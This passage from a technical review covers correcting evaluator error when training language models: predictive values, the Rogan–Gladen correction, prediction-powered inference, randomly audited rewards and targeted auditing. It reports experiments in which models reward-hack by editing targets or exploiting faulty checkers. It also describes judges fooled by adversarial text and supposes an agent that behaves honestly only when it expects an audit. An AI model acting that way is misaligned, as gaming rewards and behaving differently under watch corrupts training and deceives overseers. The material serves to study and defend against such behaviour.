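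Predictive values transfer less well than sensitivity and specificity because they also depend on how common good cases are. *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems* warns that when a model is tested on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, its predictive values will be different in a clinic where few patients are sick. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a simulation of this problem with judge models. One method translated the judge's scores directly into expected true scores, much as predictive values do. Its estimate was 0.14 too low when good responses made up 30% of the gold-labelled sample, and 0.14 too high when they made up 70%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, was off by less than 0.007 on average.

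That advantage disappears if sensitivity and specificity change too. *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, a review of AI in laboratory medicine, notes that a new mix of patients can change a test's accuracy as well as its predictive values. A new policy is likely to change both, since a better policy gives more right answers and makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

### A salt trial with urine tests

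Keogh and colleagues worked out what an internal substudy can recover when error is differential. As described earlier, they let self-reported intake $Q$ follow true intake $T$ along a straight line, with intercept $\alpha_{0i}$ and slope $\alpha_{1i}$ in group $i$ (1 for control, 2 for intervention). In the substudy, participants also give a biomarker $M$, such as sodium in urine, which is right on average:

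$$M = T + \text{random error}$$

There are two ways to estimate the effect of the intervention. One ignores the self-reports and compares the average biomarkers in the substudy, $\bar M_2 - \bar M_1$. The other takes everybody's self-reports and converts each group's average back into true intake:

$$\hat\theta_Q = \frac{\bar Q_2 - \hat\alpha_{02}}{\hat\alpha_{12}} - \frac{\bar Q_1 - \hat\alpha_{01}}{\hat\alpha_{11}}$$

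The substudy supplies the intercepts and slopes. To get the slope, Keogh and colleagues divide the covariance of self-report and biomarker by the covariance of two biomarker measurements from the same people. The random errors in the two measurements are independent, so the covariance between them equals the variance of true intake. Dividing by the variance of the biomarker itself, as ordinary regression does, would make the slope too shallow. The intercept then follows from the averages in the substudy, where $\bar Q_i^s$ is the average self-report:

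$$\hat\alpha_{0i} = \bar Q_i^s - \hat\alpha_{1i}\bar M_i$$

Putting this intercept into the conversion for one group gives

$$\frac{\bar Q_i - \hat\alpha_{0i}}{\hat\alpha_{1i}} = \bar M_i + \frac{\bar Q_i - \bar Q_i^s}{\hat\alpha_{1i}}$$

The corrected self-report is therefore the biomarker average plus an adjustment that depends on the gap between the average self-report in the whole group and in the substudy. If the substudy is a random sample, this gap shrinks to zero as the trial and its substudy grow, and the corrected estimate becomes the biomarker-only estimate. In a small substudy, the adjustment corrects for chance differences between the substudy and the whole group. If the people in the substudy happen to report more salt than the rest of their group, they probably also eat more, and the adjustment lowers the estimate.

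If both groups instead share one line, the intercepts cancel, the estimate is $(\bar Q_2 - \bar Q_1)/\hat\alpha_1$, and every self-report in the trial helps to estimate the effect. So most of what the self-reports can contribute depends on assuming that their error is the same in both groups.

Keogh and colleagues applied this to the Trial of Nonpharmacologic Intervention in the Elderly (TONE), which put some older people with high blood pressure on a low-sodium diet. They used data from 751 participants who had recalled what they ate over 24 hours and had given two urine measurements. They raised all intakes to the power 0.3 to make the distributions more symmetrical. The last row of the table follows from the fitted lines.

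| | Control | Low-sodium diet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept of self-report | 0.287 | 1.534 | |
| Slope of self-report | 0.799 | 0.494 | |
| Average true intake | 4.612 | 4.123 | −0.489 |
| Average self-report | 3.972 | 3.571 | −0.401 |

A test gave some evidence that the lines differ (p = 0.022), but the self-reports still came fairly close to the true effect. This was partly luck, because the two lines cross at an intake of about 4.09, near the diet group's average, where people would have reported nearly the same amount in either group. If the diet had not changed anyone's intake and each group's line had stayed the same, the average self-report in the diet group would have been 3.81, a false reduction of 0.16.

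Keogh and colleagues deleted the biomarkers of randomly chosen participants to imitate a smaller substudy. The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets.

| Share with biomarkers | Biomarkers only | With self-reports, separate lines | With self-reports, one shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.666 (0.138) | −0.666 (0.138) | −0.705 (0.109) |
| 25% | −0.599 (0.076) | −0.572 (0.075) | −0.606 (0.074) |
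| 50% | −0.550 (0.053) | −0.549 (0.051) | −0.565 (0.052) |
| 100% | −0.489 (0.038) | – | −0.498 (0.038) |

With biomarkers for one participant in ten, adding everyone's self-reports did not reduce the standard error. Fitting by maximum likelihood instead reduced it slightly, from 0.131 to 0.122. It fell much more under the assumption of one shared line, but that assumption was probably wrong.

Keogh and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 people with a true effect of −0.5 and differential error like that in TONE. When self-reports were about as reliable as biomarkers, wrongly assuming a shared line exaggerated the effect by 0.035 with a 10% substudy and by 0.031 with a 50% substudy. The larger substudy narrowed the 95% confidence intervals without removing the bias, so the share that contained the true effect fell from 92.5% to 85.1%. Separate lines gave unbiased estimates, and the self-reports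 still improved precision. A trial with both measurements for 100 people and self-reports alone for the other 900 was about as precise as one with biomarkers for 157 people. With recalls as noisy as those in TONE, this gain almost disappeared.

### Small shifts in reporting

*Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* (Aaby and Siddique, 2021) found, in simulations based on another sodium trial, that even slight changes in how people report can distort the estimated effect. The true effect was a 22% reduction in sodium. Changing the difference between the two groups' reporting slopes from −0.032 to −0.050 raised the apparent reduction to 32%. On the logarithmic scale used in the simulations, the true effect is −0.25 and a typical intake is about 7.9. The slope multiplies the whole intake, so a change of 0.018 lowers every report in the treated group by about 0.14, more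 than half the true effect.

Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, corrected a trial's measurement error using an external sample, a group of people outside the trial who had both an accurate and a faulty measurement. In their simulated trial, iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre, but the measurement read 5% too high in the treated group only. Haemoglobin in that group averaged about 127 grams per litre, so the error added 6.3 and nearly doubled the apparent effect. Because the error depended on the treatment, the external sample had to include some people who had received the supplement and some who had not, as in a small pilot trial.

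The number of people needed depended on how closely the faulty measurement tracked the accurate one. Without correction, the root mean squared error was between 6.5 and 7 grams per litre. A sample of 30 people reduced it to 2.9 when the two measurements shared 80% of their variance, and a sample of 50 reduced it to 4.5 when they shared 50%. When they shared only 20%, correcting with a sample of 50 increased the error to 92. The correction divides by an estimated slope, which can be close to zero in a small sample. This makes the corrected value unstable, just as a small $J$ does for the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

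To compare an old policy with a new one, a developer therefore needs gold labels on responses from both. With labels from the old policy alone, the developer can't tell how the feedback errors differ under the new one.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers have developed a method that needs no model of the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small gold-labelled sample with predictions for a much larger one. Suppose an evaluator scores $n$ responses of a policy, and an expert labels a separate random sample of $m$ responses that the evaluator also scores. The estimate of the true average is

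$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat r_j - r^*_j)$$

which is the evaluator's average minus its average error on the gold-labelled responses. In the shortcut example, half of the responses were shortcuts by step 46 and the evaluator accepted 75% of all responses. Its average error was then +50 points, so the estimate is 75% − 50% = 25%, which is correct. The developer does not need to know that the shortcut exists. Separate error rates for each behaviour would require somebody to identify it first.

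The idea is older than its name. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that survey statisticians call the same formula the difference estimator. They also trace a refined version, PPI++, to a survey method from 1976. PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced, multiplies the evaluator's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar r^*_{\text{gold}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar{\hat r}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{\hat r}_{\text{gold}}\bigr)$$

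Here $\bar r^*_{\text{gold}}$ is the average gold label, and the bracket is the evaluator's average on the remaining responses minus its average on the gold-labelled ones. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the gold labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the original method.

This has the same form as the corrected self-report in the salt trial, where the weight was $1/\hat\alpha_{1i}$. For an evaluator that accepts or rejects, the slope is the Youden index $J$, so the Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates from the same gold-labelled sample has $\lambda = 1/J$. All these methods start from the average gold label and use the evaluator to adjust for a gold-labelled sample that is unrepresentative by chance, and they differ only in the size of the adjustment.

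### When the evaluator saves labels

If the evaluator scores a very large number of responses, the variance of the estimate comes almost entirely from the $m$ gold-labelled ones. It is then

$$\text{gold labels only: } \frac{\text{Var}(r^*)}{m}, \qquad \text{original method: } \frac{\text{Var}(\hat r - r^*)}{m}, \qquad \text{best weight: } \frac{(1-r^2)\,\text{Var}(r^*)}{m}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the gold labels. These expressions follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The next table applies them to three evaluators and a policy that is right half the time. The first row uses the error rates from the first table, and the second uses those of the language model that checked MATH-500 answers. The last three columns give the number of gold labels that would be equally precise on their own.

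| False positive / false negative rate | $J$ | $r$ | 100 gold labels, original method | 100 gold labels, best weight | 100 gold labels, Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 169 | 198 | 98 |
| 33.6% / 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 104 | 135 | 35 |
| 50% / 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 56 | 101 | 1 |

A good evaluator can roughly halve the number of gold labels needed for a given precision. The original method helps only if $\text{Var}(\hat r) < 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat r, r^*)$. For an evaluator that accepts about the right share of responses overall, this means a $J$ above one half. An evaluator that fails this condition makes the estimate less precise than using the gold labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not reduce the number of gold labels needed in any of the three rows, because its weight of $1/J$ is too large. It is useful mainly when the error rates come from a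 large sample elsewhere, but those rates may not transfer.

As with predictive values, an evaluator that accepts every response adds nothing here, because the bracket in the formula is always zero.

Evaluators also cost money. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a gold label costs about 16 times as much as a judge's score. If a gold label costs $c$ times as much, the cheapest mix that reaches a given precision costs

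$$\left(\sqrt{1-r^2} + \frac{r}{\sqrt{c}}\right)^2$$

times as much as gold labels alone, provided the mix has more judge scores than gold labels. At $c = 16$, the first evaluator in the table saves 21% and the second saves 2%. The third is not worth using. Savings increase as gold labels become more expensive, but they cannot exceed $r^2$, which is 49% for the first evaluator.

In a small sample, the best weight is uncertain. The claim by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic that PPI++ intervals "always improve" on those from gold labels alone holds only in large samples, as Mani and colleagues show. For normally distributed data with $m$ gold labels, PPI++ beats gold labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{m-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Using the same labels both to choose the weight and to calculate the average also biases the estimate and can make its interval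 too narrow. Splitting the labels between the two tasks avoids both problems but raises the required correlation to $1/\sqrt{m/2-2}$, or 0.35 for 20 labels.

Practical results agree with the arithmetic. *The RAT* (2026) studied systems that search documents before answering, starting with 200 human-labelled examples and adding labels from a judge model. The judge had a high false positive rate, and the paper concluded that even large numbers of judge labels could not replace a modest amount of human labelling.

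### Which responses to label

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the gold-labelled responses are a random sample. A developer may prefer to check suspicious responses, or equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones, but then has to weight the results. Suppose an evaluator accepts 900 of 1,000 responses, and an expert checks 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. The expert finds that 30 of the accepted responses and 5 of the rejected ones are good, which is 35% of those checked. Weighting each group by its share of all 1,000 responses gives an estimate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%.

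Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata*, found that such weights are essential when error is differential. They simulated a survey about trust in healthcare that sampled patients by the ethnicity in their medical records. The recorded ethnicity was sometimes wrong, and the error rate varied with the patients' survey answers. The true coefficient for Asian patients was −0.50. An unweighted analysis gave −0.81, adding the recorded ethnicity to the model gave −2.16, and the weighted analysis gave −0.52.

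Targeted sampling also has limited benefits. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* generally recommends random samples. In its simulations, choosing people with extreme measurements improved precision slightly, and only when error was non-differential. It also increased the bias of the standard correction.

Difficult cases are still useful for finding an evaluator's weaknesses, but not for measuring its average accuracy. When Crayton checked a scorer on 550 responses chosen mostly for difficulty, the scorer's F1 was 0.669, compared with 0.916 on a balanced sample. Under the neutral prompt, 67% of the claims it flagged as unsupported were actually unsupported in the difficult sample, compared with 96% in the balanced one.

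### Comparing two fixed policies

To compare two policies, a developer can apply prediction-powered inference to each and subtract one estimate from the other. The result is the evaluator's reported difference minus the difference in its average errors. In the salt trial where coaching reversed the effect, the questionnaire put compliance 11 points higher in the coached group. It overstated compliance by 26 points in that group and by 5 in the uncoached group, so the corrected difference is 11 − 21 = −10 points, which is the true value. This works however much the errors differ, but it requires gold labels from both groups.

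Researchers disagree about whether labels from one policy can serve for another, because they start from different assumptions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains valid when the gold-labelled sample and the test responses contain different shares of good answers, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* favours prediction-powered methods because they are more precise when the gold-labelled sample is random. Reusing error rates across policies requires that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, which is not true of action-dependent errors. There is still a financial incentive for reuse, since *Causal Judge Evaluation* calculates that the savings from calibrating a judge once and using it for many policies approach the full 16-fold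 difference in price.

Fiedler compared these choices on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam that includes the biology questions mentioned earlier. The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
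|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Sharing error rates made the comparison worse in both subjects. In mathematics, the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between the two models, so testing for a difference would have given a developer no clear reason to avoid sharing. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but left very wide intervals. PPI++ did best, although in biology it overstated the difference and its interval missed the true value. The judge's $J$ on Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so the estimate for Gemma relied almost entirely on the gold-labelled questions. If Gemma did unusually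 well on those, the judge's labels could not correct for it.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a compromise between assuming that all kinds of output share the same error rates and measuring the rates separately for each kind. The method builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let the rates vary between kinds of output. The estimate is only as reliable as those limits, which have to come from gold labels or from judgment.

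Crayton's study suggests how many labels are needed to compare two prompts. One follow-up prompt told the model that an invented thing was real and asked for a direct answer. This raised unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 11.3 points as measured by the scorer and 7.0 points as measured by the reference rater. Crayton then corrected the scorer's result using separate error rates for each prompt, each estimated from 48 labelled responses, and got an increase of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the same 300 cases under both prompts, without using the scorer, gave a much narrower interval, from 2.1 to 11.8 points. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false positive rates between two prompts would take about 292 truly negative responses per prompt.

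## Checking feedback while the policy changes

Training changes the policy at every step, so gold labels collected before training gradually become less useful. A developer can instead label some of the current policy's responses throughout training and incorporate those labels into the reward.

### How a validation sample expires

In the shortcut example, error rates from before training were nearly useless by step 46, because shortcuts had grown from 1% to half of all responses. Every shortcut is a wrong acceptance, so the gap between observed and true reward grows as shortcuts become more common. The gap grows by only 1.7 points over the first ten steps but by 24 points between steps 41 and 51, so a developer who compared samples only from the first ten steps might wrongly decide that checking every ten steps is enough.

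Reweighting can keep old labels useful for longer. The developer weights each old response by how much more often the new policy produces it, so by step 46 each shortcut in the original sample would count about 50 times. But 37% of 100-response samples from before training contain no shortcuts, and reweighting those samples cannot reveal the error.

Some validation data remains useful as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment with weak programming tests, checking 16 responses per task in advance predicted which tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests cut the number of wrong programs accepted by about half.

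A developer cannot tell from the training record alone which of these situations they are in. Moya and colleagues prove this for an evaluator that never rejects a correct response. If the evaluator gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted response is correct and in one where some are wrong, the policy receives the same updates and writes the same responses in both. Any alarm that uses only this record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without also losing correct answers. This includes a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy. An alarm can still work if it draws on outside knowledge, for example that a legitimate solution does not need to overwrite its tests.

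A developer can get this knowledge from gold labels by running a rolling validation substudy, labelling a fresh random sample of the current policy's responses at every step or every few steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend a minimal version, reporting an evaluator's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Almost all the error rates they found in the literature come from fixed sets of responses.

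### A reward with random audits

The same labels can correct the reward itself. After the policy has finished a response, a random draw decides whether to audit it, that is, to obtain a gold label. The probability $p$ of an audit is known. Let $A$ be 1 if the draw selects the response and 0 if it does not. The audited reward is

$$\tilde r = \hat r + \frac{A}{p}\,(r^* - \hat r)$$

An unaudited response keeps its observed reward. An audited one also receives the evaluator's error with the sign reversed, multiplied by $1/p$ to make up for the errors that nobody checked. Because the draw does not depend on the true reward, and $A$ averages $p$,

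$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid y] = \hat r + \frac{p}{p}\,(r^* - \hat r) = r^*$$

This holds for every single response $y$, so it also holds for the policy gradient, which weights each reward by a quantity that depends only on the response:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde r\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r^*\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\bigr]$$

The proof does not depend on how often the evaluator errs or why, so the developer does not have to know which behaviours cause errors. Changing the policy does no harm because each batch has its own labels. Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, and prediction-powered inference uses the same idea.

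The cost is extra variance. For a given response it is

$$\text{Var}(\tilde r \mid y) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,(r^* - \hat r)^2$$

which is zero wherever the evaluator is right. Take a shortcut with $p = 0.1$. Nine times in ten it escapes an audit and earns 1. Otherwise it earns 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, as it should be, and the variance is 9. An honest attempt still averages 0.5, so with enough responses per step the odds of the shortcut fall by about 10% per step instead of rising by 11%.

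Averaged over all responses, the added variance is $(1-p)/p$ times the share the evaluator misjudges. The next table compares the audited reward with a simpler method that discards the evaluator and learns only from the audited tenth of responses. For each method, it gives the variance, per response produced, of the estimate of the average true reward.

| Share of shortcuts | Every response gold-labelled | Audited reward, $p = 0.1$ | Audited responses only, $p = 0.1$ |
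|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| 7% | 0.25 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 4.7 | 1.9 |

The evaluator makes the labels far more useful while shortcuts are rare, but it only adds noise once half of all responses are shortcuts. Using the labels with the evaluator and using them alone work equally well when the share of misjudged responses equals the variance of the true reward. Audits therefore need the fewest labels if they begin before an error has spread.

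A developer can lower the variance by starting from a better guess than the raw verdict. Ameur and colleagues do this when they measure the average performance of a fixed agent. They replace $\hat r$ with a prediction $m$ of the true reward, based on the judge's verdict and on features of the trajectory:

$$\tilde r = m + \frac{A}{p}\,(r^* - m)$$

The result is unbiased even if the prediction is poor, provided that a response's own label isn't used to predict it. The same formula works as a training reward. If earlier audits have exposed the shortcut, its prediction is 0, and it earns 0 with or without an audit. Out-of-date predictive values undervalue progress, but here the audits correct them on average. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits as the default whenever there is money for them, because the developer controls the random draw, whereas any model of a judge's errors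 may be wrong.

### What breaks the guarantee

The large negative rewards are essential. If the training software raises every reward below −1 to −1, the shortcut earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. That is more than an honest attempt earns, so the shortcut spreads again.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect. In a group of $K$ responses, no advantage can fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$. For a group of eight the limit is about −2.5, however large the penalty. As one response approaches this limit, each of the others approaches +0.35, including any shortcuts that escaped an audit. The researchers calculated the effect for a group of four shortcuts and four honest failures, with a penalty that puts a caught shortcut below an honest failure. The sum of the shortcuts' advantages, divided by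 the group size, was −0.468 if all the shortcuts were audited and +0.468 if none were. With random audits of 28% and the $1/p$ correction, it was +0.016, so training would hardly discourage shortcuts. Subtracting the group average alone does not cause this problem. Optimisers that rescale each update, and limits on the update's size, also make the guarantee inexact.

If the gold labels are wrong, auditing replaces one bias with another. The audited reward matches the gold label on average, so training pushes the policy towards any behaviour that the gold evaluator overrates. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write answers that the gold judge also overrated. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

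The formula must also use the true probability of an audit as $p$. Suppose that reviewers skip half of the shortcuts they receive because the trajectories are long and tedious. The true probability is then 0.05, but the formula still divides by 0.1, so a shortcut earns 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 on average, as much as an honest attempt. An agent that could predict audits could work honestly when it expected one and take the shortcut otherwise, so that every shortcut earned 1. Selecting responses for audit only after they are complete prevents this, as long as nothing about the task reveals which ones will be selected.

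### How many labels, and on which responses

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that makes up a share $f$ of responses, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

random labels. For $f = 1\%$ this is 299, and for $f = 0.1\%$ it is 2,995. Measuring a behaviour takes more labels than finding it. Estimating a 1% share to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500.

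Choosing which responses to check by their observed score can reduce these numbers. In the shortcut example, the evaluator accepts 50.5% of responses before training, including every shortcut, so checking only accepted responses nearly doubles the frequency of shortcuts among those checked, to 1.98%, and halves the number of labels to 150. For the audited reward, limiting audits to accepted responses allows $p = 0.198$ for each of them on the same budget, and the added variance falls from 0.09 to 0.04. But right answers that the evaluator rejects would then never receive a label, and those errors would stay in the reward.

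The same reasoning applies to kinds of behaviour. For a fixed budget, the added variance is smallest if each kind's audit probability is proportional to the square root of its error rate. In the earlier two-style example, the evaluator misjudges 30% of confident answers and 15% of plain ones, so confident answers should get about 1.4 times as many audits per response.

Mitani and colleagues show that sampling equally from each recorded category can make estimates for a rare group more precise, even when some of the records are wrong. In their simulated survey, Asian patients were 1% of the population. Choosing 2,500 people at random gave a standard error of 0.79 for this group's coefficient. Choosing 500 from each of five recorded ethnicities, some of them wrong, reduced it to 0.28. The standard error for low income, which wasn't used in the sampling, rose from 0.12 to 0.15. This suggests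 auditing an agent's rare behaviours more often than random sampling would.

No kind of response should have an audit probability $p$ near zero, because training may later favour a behaviour that causes no errors today. A very small $p$ also produces rewards of very large magnitude. At $p = 0.01$, for example, a caught shortcut receives a reward of −99.

Finally, the developer has to decide when to audit. Before training, a random sample of 150 labelled responses has a 78% chance of including a shortcut. If the developer instead labels ten responses at every step, the chance reaches 95% at step 14, also after 150 labels, because the shortcut becomes more common during training and makes up 4% of responses by then. Spreading out the labels delays the warning, but it also catches behaviours that the policy did not have at the start.

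### What gold labels did in training

In their arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues used the faulty checker on most steps and an exact one on the rest. For the faults that had made training level off early, using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to make training slower instead of stalled. For the fault that had made training collapse, the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact checker on every second step.

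The shortcut example suggests why collapse is so much harder to prevent. Let honest attempts succeed with probability $h$, and let the developer use a true evaluator on a share $q$ of steps. The shortcut's average advantage over an honest attempt is

$$(1-q)(1-h) - q\,h = 1 - h - q$$

With $h = 0.5$, using a true evaluator on one step in ten reduces this from 0.5 to 0.4, so the shortcut spreads 20% more slowly. Stopping the shortcut requires a true evaluator on half of the steps. The audited reward stops it with a tenth of the labels because it multiplies each correction by $1/p$, while a plain schedule gives true and faulty verdicts the same weight.

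In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. All responses on the steps scored by that checker then earned the same reward and caused no update, so the models learned only on the steps scored by the exact checker. A model trained this way can score well and still have a habit of including the trigger, which would later make the faulty checker accept wrong answers.

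Li and colleagues tested the audited reward more directly, in two programming environments where models could cheat. In one, Countdown-Code, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own file. At the start of training, which lasted 40 steps, the models already cheated in about a quarter of their responses. When the researchers audited 28% of accepted responses at random, applied the $1/p$ correction and did not divide by the standard deviation, cheating fell below 1% in all three runs. In a single run with the division restored, the model still cheated in 19% of its responses over the last ten steps.

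These runs used the extra penalty, so a caught cheat earned less than an honest failure. In a single run where a caught cheat earned the same on average as an honest failure, as it does under the true reward, 15% of responses still cheated at the end. This is probably because, when every response to a question either fails or cheats, they all get the same true reward, so training on that question doesn't discourage cheating. An unbiased reward can therefore be too weak to remove a shortcut quickly.

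On new problems, models trained with the randomly audited reward also scored 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than models trained with a targeted method on the same budget. The loss came from the noise of the random audits, not from the reward they were estimating, because auditing every accepted response gave results within about two points of the targeted method.

The targeted method audits whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest responses passed. If $k$ of $K$ responses pass, each passing response has an advantage of

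$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16, this is 3.75 for a cheat that passes alone and 0.25 for one that passes along with 14 others. Labeling the first cheat therefore prevents much more harm. The method applies its penalty without the factor $1/p$, so it is biased, but its updates are less noisy.

In the other environment, based on LeetCode programming problems, the targeted method nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps. Random audits with the same penalty, also without the factor $1/p$, left cheating at 36% to 56% of responses, compared with 53% with no audits. They failed because cheating still earned more on average than failing honestly. An accepted response earned a reward of 3.5, a caught cheat −2.5 and an honest failure 0.5, so cheating averaged 1.5 even when one in three acceptances was audited. The targeted method worked when 20% of acceptances were audited,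 but not when 10% were.

Moya and colleagues achieved a similar result in another way. They used the audited responses to calculate a direction of change to the model that would reduce wrong acceptances. They then removed the part of this change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, so that probability taken from wrong acceptances went to right answers. In their digit-replacement task, 2.2% of answers were correct after ordinary training. With this correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their guarantee assumes that the audits cover every kind of wrong acceptance, which is easier to ensure in a task with one planted shortcut.

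All these experiments used small models and cheap, reliable gold labels. Li and colleagues point out that they chose to limit the budget in their environments. They did not test an expensive or fallible gold evaluator, the case where a developer would most want to use fewer labels.

### Choosing which questions to label

When the missing information is the answer key, one label corrects the rewards of a whole group. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* for majority-vote training, where the policy's most common answer serves as the key. They obtained true answers for 20% of the mathematics questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these labels prevented collapse when they were targeted but not when they were placed at random.

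To decide which questions to label, Wang and colleagues ask how much the true answer would change the update. If $A$ is the list of a group's advantages under the true key and $\tilde A$ the list under the majority key, the corrective advantage gap is

$$\lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

the square root of the summed squared differences. In the earlier example of a wrong majority answer, the gap is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ when two of the ten attempts give that answer and none is right. It is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ when nine attempts give it and the tenth is right. A label is worth most where the policy is confidently wrong, and such questions look from the outside like those it has mastered.

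The gap depends on the true answer, so a developer cannot calculate it before buying that answer. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts the gap with two small classifiers trained on the true answers bought so far. The classifiers use the model's internal activations, its response lengths and the spread of its answers. CARE keeps majority keys that are probably right, buys true answers for questions with a large predicted gap, and drops the remaining questions. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

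| Answer keys used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen by the actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing the right questions explains only part of CARE's success. CARE did better than selection by the actual gap, even though no practical method could match that gap as a guide to which labels matter. It did so because it also dropped doubtful questions, while the other methods trained on every majority key they had not replaced. When Wang and colleagues removed those unreplaced keys, even random labelling gave better results. Training also remained stable when they simply hid the wrong keys. A developer with few gold labels may therefore gain as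 much from discarding suspect feedback as from choosing the right questions to check.

Earlier theory on collecting reward labels gives stronger guarantees, but it assumes that errors of this kind don't occur. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) let an agent explore without any reward and then ask a person about the situations where plausible reward functions disagree most. The number of questions does not grow as the developer demands a better policy. Because the agent collects all its experience before it sees a reward, the sample also can't become outdated during training. But the theory defines a good action as one that the person calls good more than half the time, so if an action consistently misleads the person into calling it good, the method learns that it is good.

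### Retraining the evaluator on its mistakes

Gold labels can also improve the evaluator. In iterated reward-model training, developers collect new judgments on the current policy's responses, refit the reward model and continue training the policy. Each round fixes weaknesses that have already appeared in the policy's responses. Suppose the evaluator in the shortcut example also accepts a second shortcut, which initially makes up 0.1% of responses. A sample of 299 responses would probably include the first shortcut but has only a 26% chance of including the second. If the developer fixes only the first, the second would reach half of all responses after about 69 steps. Developers therefore have to retrain the evaluator often enough to catch new weaknesses before they spread.

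The audited reward works well with retraining the evaluator. A more accurate evaluator reduces the variance that audits add, and the audits correct the remaining errors. The developer can use the same labels for auditing and retraining, but must retrain only on labels from earlier steps so that no label influences the prediction for its own response.

Another approach is to look for weaknesses before the policy exploits them. Li, Wu and Liu (*AdvJudge-Zero*, 2025) automatically searched for short pieces of text that make judge models approve wrong answers, and retrained a 30-billion-parameter judge to reject them. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with ten runs using the original judge and ten using the retrained one. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 responses.

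| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances per run, mean | 655 | 42 |
| Wrong acceptances per run, median | 168 | 40 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct responses | 15.4% | 19.0% |

Gupta and Joshi report medians, which show that a few very bad runs account for much of the difference in the means. Most of the responses that the original judge wrongly accepted were empty. The hardened judge rejected nearly all of the empty ones, although it was retrained to block other kinds of text. On a second set of problems, hardening the judge reduced collapsed runs from three in ten to none.

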